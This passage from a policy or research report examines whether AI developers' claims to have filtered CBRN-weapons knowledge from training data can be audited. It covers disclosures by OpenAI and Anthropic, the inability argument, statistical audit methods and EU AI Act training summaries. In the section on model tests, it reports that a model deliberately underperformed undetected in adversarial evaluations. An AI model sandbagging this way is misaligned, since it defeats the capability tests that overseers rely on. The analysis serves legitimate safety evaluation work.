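For hazardous knowledge, the main concern is what a model can do after training on the filtered data. This depends on how much relevant text remains, how often the same information recurs and what the text contains. One complete set of instructions could matter more than thousands of pages that mention a disease, but a count of missed documents gives every document equal weight. Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness because they measure knowledge of separate facts rather than the ability to carry out a project.

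Removing more toxic language may not help. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two experiments in which, after safety training, models trained on data filtered for toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question but not to insult someone, and that some exposure to harmful text may help it recognise what to refuse.

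## What the audits imply for claims that hazardous knowledge was filtered out

Several AI developers say they remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons before training language models. Outsiders can't check this the way they checked LAION-5B and C4, because the developers keep their training data secret. But the audits of open datasets show where such a claim is most likely to be wrong, and what a developer would have to publish to support it.

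### What developers claim and publish

OpenAI made one of the clearest filtering claims about a released model in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download. In the model card, which describes the models' training and safety tests, OpenAI writes that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper about the same models, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI gave no figure for the share of hazardous text the filters caught or for the amount of text they removed.

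METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of this work and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting. The six most urgent included extra checks on a test about laboratory protocols and more suitable biology data for further training. These recommendations concern how OpenAI tested the finished model, so they don't show how well the filter worked.

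Anthropic has published more detail, but about an experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document in a pretraining dataset with a classifier, removed those above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. They do not state that any released Claude model uses the filter. On WMDP, the family of multiple-choice tests that includes WMDP-Bio, filtering lowered a model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

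Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing the classifier, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write some. The harmful documents answered WMDP questions, and the harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. On these documents, the classifier they chose had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so 0.94 is compatible with any recall between 89% and 100%. The post gives no recall for real web pages. The researchers also read some of the documents the filter had flagged and found that these contained the information the filter was meant to remove. This is evidence of the filter's precision, but it doesn't measure how much harmful text the filter missed.

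More recent documents are less specific. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a "data processing pipeline" that reduces personal information, among other things, and names no CBRN filter. The corresponding section of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Meta credits pretraining filters, later safety training and system-level guardrails for its Muse Spark model's refusals to answer questions about biological and chemical weapons, but a model can refuse to provide information it learned in training.

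A developer may filter CBRN material from its training data without mentioning it in the model card. Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could certainly filter their data this way, "and who knows if they do it". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered, which makes filters hard to compare.

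Claims about biological models may be easier to check. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Filters can use the organism labels that sequence databases usually include, whereas web pages have no label for hazardous knowledge.

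### The inability argument

Filtering matters most for models that people can download. O'Brien and colleagues point out that refusal training and input filters are fragile, and that they are only plausible safeguards while users reach the model through a service the developer monitors. If a model never learned the hazardous knowledge, an attacker who removes its refusals gains much less. This is the inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. For a filtered model it has four steps:

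| Step | Findings that bear on it |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer correctly defined which documents are hazardous. | C4's blocklist removed medical and legal pages but passed abusive pages without a listed word. Shilov and colleagues' model learned some biology from articles on neighbouring subjects. |
| 2. The filter caught nearly all of them. | LAION's tagger caught 4 of 12 sexual images in LAION's own check. Thiel found abuse images that LAION's filter had passed. |
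| 3. What remains is too little to teach the capability. | The dataset audits provide no evidence. A few training experiments do, for other subjects or small models. |
| 4. The model therefore lacks the capability. | O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use hazardous information in a prompt and could relearn it through further training. |

On step 3, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. For images, they probably can, since Friedrich and colleagues' image generators still produced unsafe images when trained only on images the classifier had not flagged.

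If one step fails, the developer can't cite the filter as the reason the model lacks a hazardous capability. The failure doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because a small model may lack the capability even if nobody filtered its data.

Anthropic does not seem to rely on its most capable models being unable to perform hazardous tasks. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable's additional safeguards prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards would serve little purpose if the underlying model could not perform those tasks.

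### What carries over from the audits

Developers' own tests can miss what outsiders later find, as LAION's hand-labelled sample did. But CommonPool's curators and outside auditors measured similar recall for its face blurring, so developers' figures aren't always far off.

The Anthropic experiment is a closer example of a misleading test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the prohibited content, did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues combined it with the cheaper classifier in a two-step filter. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, it probably cleared many of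 the hazardous ones. Chen and colleagues discovered the problem by training models on the filtered data, whereas someone with only the F1 scores might have chosen this filter.

A filter also fails when its definition of hazardous content is wrong, even if it applies that definition accurately. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reviewed only documents flagged by their blocklist of technical terms, so a relevant page written in plain language could get through unscored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering is difficult because the web is multilingual and because whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

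The definition must also specify how much text to judge at once. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which uses medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, reports that models can learn effectively from short passages inside longer documents. A filter that keeps or drops whole documents will either miss such passages or remove a lot of harmless text with them.

Finally, developers may keep material they have flagged. LAION kept most of the links it had scored as unsafe. OpenAI's halving of several biology datasets is a milder case. Halving a dataset at random reduces how often a fact appears in training, which may weaken what the model learns, but it rarely removes the fact altogether. If ten documents contain the fact, the chance that all ten are dropped is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). OpenAI's CBRN filters may already have removed the most dangerous documents,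 in which case the remaining half was mostly ordinary biology.

A threshold can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues highlight the results for a threshold of 0.939, at which the model's other abilities did not decline. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a document that scored 0.9 stayed in the training data.

### What does not carry over

Auditors looking for hazardous knowledge have no equivalent of the databases of known abuse images that Thiel used, and such a database would help them much less. A translation, summary or complete rewording of a text can convey the same fact, but no fingerprint of the original would match it. Searching a full-text index for passages from known hazardous papers has the same limit.

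Text is easier to audit than images in one respect. It is generally legal to read a scientific paper about a pathogen, so auditors can have experts judge the documents directly, whereas only a few authorised bodies may view suspected abuse images. But the experts may disagree about whether a passage would materially help someone build a weapon.

Unlike one missed abuse image, one missed document about a weapon may make no difference, because building the weapon takes many pieces of knowledge and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Finding ten hazardous documents in a dataset therefore doesn't show that a model trained on it is dangerous. The model could also be unsafe even if an audit finds none, because it could put the same knowledge together from documents that look harmless individually.

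### Replies from defenders of filtering

Defenders of filtering can argue that a filter does not have to be perfect. *Deep Ignorance* supports this, since its filtered models did no better than guessing on one version of the test even though some relevant text had probably got through. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites studies in which undoing filtering through further training took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards.

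Imperfect filters can clearly help, but nobody knows how imperfect they can be. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a subject during pretraining, and notes that the model can still train normally on any documents the classifier misses. Its experiments used medical knowledge and models of up to about a billion parameters, and did not systematically vary the classifier's quality. Until somebody tests classifiers of varying quality on hazardous subjects and larger models, a developer who reports 95% recall can't say whether that is enough. Chen and colleagues' filter had a high F1 score on synthetic documents, but the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

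Another reply is that developers can remove more text than necessary without doing much harm to the model. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues saw much loss of general ability, although Chen's group found that a more aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. This reply seems right for a general-purpose model with plenty of training text. It is weaker when text is scarce, or when useful and dangerous skills overlap closely, as they do in defending and attacking computer systems.

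Removing more text also doesn't correct a bad definition. Lowering the threshold catches documents that the classifier already scores as somewhat suspicious. A hazardous page in a language that the classifier handles poorly may score close to zero, and a threshold low enough to catch it would remove too much other text.

The best reply is that developers can test the model itself. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI further trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, on biology and cybersecurity. It reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model still did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either area. If such a test is good enough, the filter's recall hardly matters, because the test measures the model's hazardous capabilities directly.

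But a model test can miss the same things as a filter. Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions both to write the harmful documents for testing their classifier and to measure what the trained model knew, so neither test would reveal hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover. A real attacker may also have better training data than the testers. A capable model may hide what it can do. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that, in adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected.

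A good result also doesn't show that the filter caused it. To establish that, a developer has to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, as Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues did. Tests of the finished model can reveal a failed filter only after training, when the developer may have to repeat the whole run. Checking the data first is therefore worthwhile even for someone who trusts the model tests.

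### An illustrative audit

Suppose a developer has 5 billion documents, of which 1 in 100,000 is hazardous. That is 50,000 hazardous documents. A filter with a recall of 95% removes 47,500 and leaves 2,500:

5,000,000,000 × 0.00001 × (1 − 0.95) = 2,500

Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random documents from a filtered dataset of 5 billion and finds nothing hazardous. By the rule of three, this shows only that the dataset probably contains fewer than 1.5 million hazardous documents. It doesn't show whether the filter removed anything. If there were 50,000 hazardous documents before filtering and the filter missed them all, a random sample of 10,000 would still contain none of them about 90% of the time.

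After filtering, about one document in 2 million is hazardous, so an auditor needs a sample of about 6 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

The auditor can avoid most of this work by sampling documents that the filter almost removed. Suppose 5 million documents scored just below the filter's threshold, and they include 2,000 of the 2,500 hazardous documents the filter missed. Then one in every 2,500 of those 5 million is hazardous, and the auditor needs to read only about 7,500 for a 95% chance of finding one.

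This assumes that most of the hazardous documents the filter missed scored just below its cutoff. The other 500 hazardous documents are spread over nearly 5 billion with lower scores, so finding even one would take a sample of about 30 million. These failures may also be more worrying, because the documents' scores gave no sign that they were hazardous. Thiel's search of LAION-5B was similarly biased towards high-scoring items.

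**Planting test documents.** The auditor can also collect 300 documents known to be hazardous and run them through a copy of the filter, so that they never enter the training data. If the filter catches 285, its recall is about 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92% to 97%. To turn this into a number of missed documents, the auditor also has to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter removed, by having experts read a sample of what it took out:

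missed documents = hazardous documents removed × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

With 47,500 documents removed, an estimated 2,500 remain, with a range of about 1,500 to 4,100 based on the interval for the recall. This is far more precise than the upper limit of 1.5 million from a random sample of 10,000 documents.

The calculation assumes that the planted documents resemble the hazardous documents in the real data. Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents apparently did not. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a classifier that detects nuclear-weapons questions in conversations with Claude. It found that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data does not capture well. That classifier also had something like a blind test when it flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running. An equivalent test for a pretraining filter would use real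 documents, in several languages and formats, chosen by people who have not seen the developer's definition.

A separate team could estimate the recall of the developer's filter by building its own filter and running it on the unfiltered data. If the second filter finds 40,000 documents that experts judge to be hazardous, and the developer's filter had removed 38,000 of them, the developer's recall is about 95%, by the same reasoning as in capture–recapture.

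This only works if the two filters make different mistakes. Suppose there are another 20,000 hazardous documents that neither filter recognises, perhaps because both teams trained their filters on English text. The developer's true recall would be 68%, with 22,500 documents missed, but the auditor would still calculate 95%. This problem is likely if the second team labels its examples using the same benchmark or language model as the first.

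### What access an auditor would need

Planting documents requires the least access, because the auditor only has to submit documents to the filter and see which ones it removes, without reading the training data. To estimate how many documents the filter missed, experts also need to see a sample of what it removed.

To sample near the threshold, an auditor needs the filter's scores and the text of the documents. To run a second filter, the auditor needs the unfiltered data, which the developer must have kept. LAION did not keep its unfiltered data. The developer would not have to hand over any of this, because the auditor could work on the company's premises and publish only counts. That would protect trade secrets and avoid creating another collection of hazardous documents.

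The auditor would also need the written definition of hazardous content, the filter's threshold, and a list of sources that the developer exempted from the filter or reduced rather than removed. That list should include text generated by other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for Astra. Text from an older model could contain hazardous knowledge and pass it on to a new one, even if the filter on the web data is perfect.

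None of this shows whether the missed documents are enough to teach the capability. To test that, the developer would have to train comparable models on filtered and unfiltered data and give the auditor access to both. This would be very expensive at full scale, so the comparison would probably have to use smaller models.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though this may provide less of this access than it appears to. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office has enforced the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

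The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on removing illegal content, such as CSAM, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. Developers need only describe their measures in general terms. Some weapons instructions might count as terrorist content, but a research paper that helps someone build a weapon can be lawful, so a developer can complete the section without mentioning a CBRN filter.

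This is partly deliberate. The Commission wanted the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, though it also hoped researchers would use it to evaluate a model's risks. It chose to keep the details of how developers curate their data confidential. The template asks for the size of the training data only in very broad ranges, and the AI Office does not check whether a developer used any specific content. The AI Act separately requires risk assessments for the most advanced models, but developers don't report on those in the summary.

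The published training-data summaries describe filtering only briefly. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content in GPT-6 Astra's training data "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither summary gives an error rate or mentions CBRN material.

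The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its method. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5's a C, and gives both a D+ for usefulness. Apertus, the Swiss model with openly documented data, gets an A and an A+. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab objects to phrases such as "may use", which leave unclear whether a company applied a filter to a particular model.

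The AI Accountability Lab has found 80 summaries so far. It lists another 46 models, including gpt-oss, that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, so an outsider could search its public archive for hazardous documents and estimate how common they are before filtering. But the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers who name Common Crawl don't specify which snapshots they used. Even with the exact snapshots, an outsider would still need the developer's help to find out which documents passed the filter.
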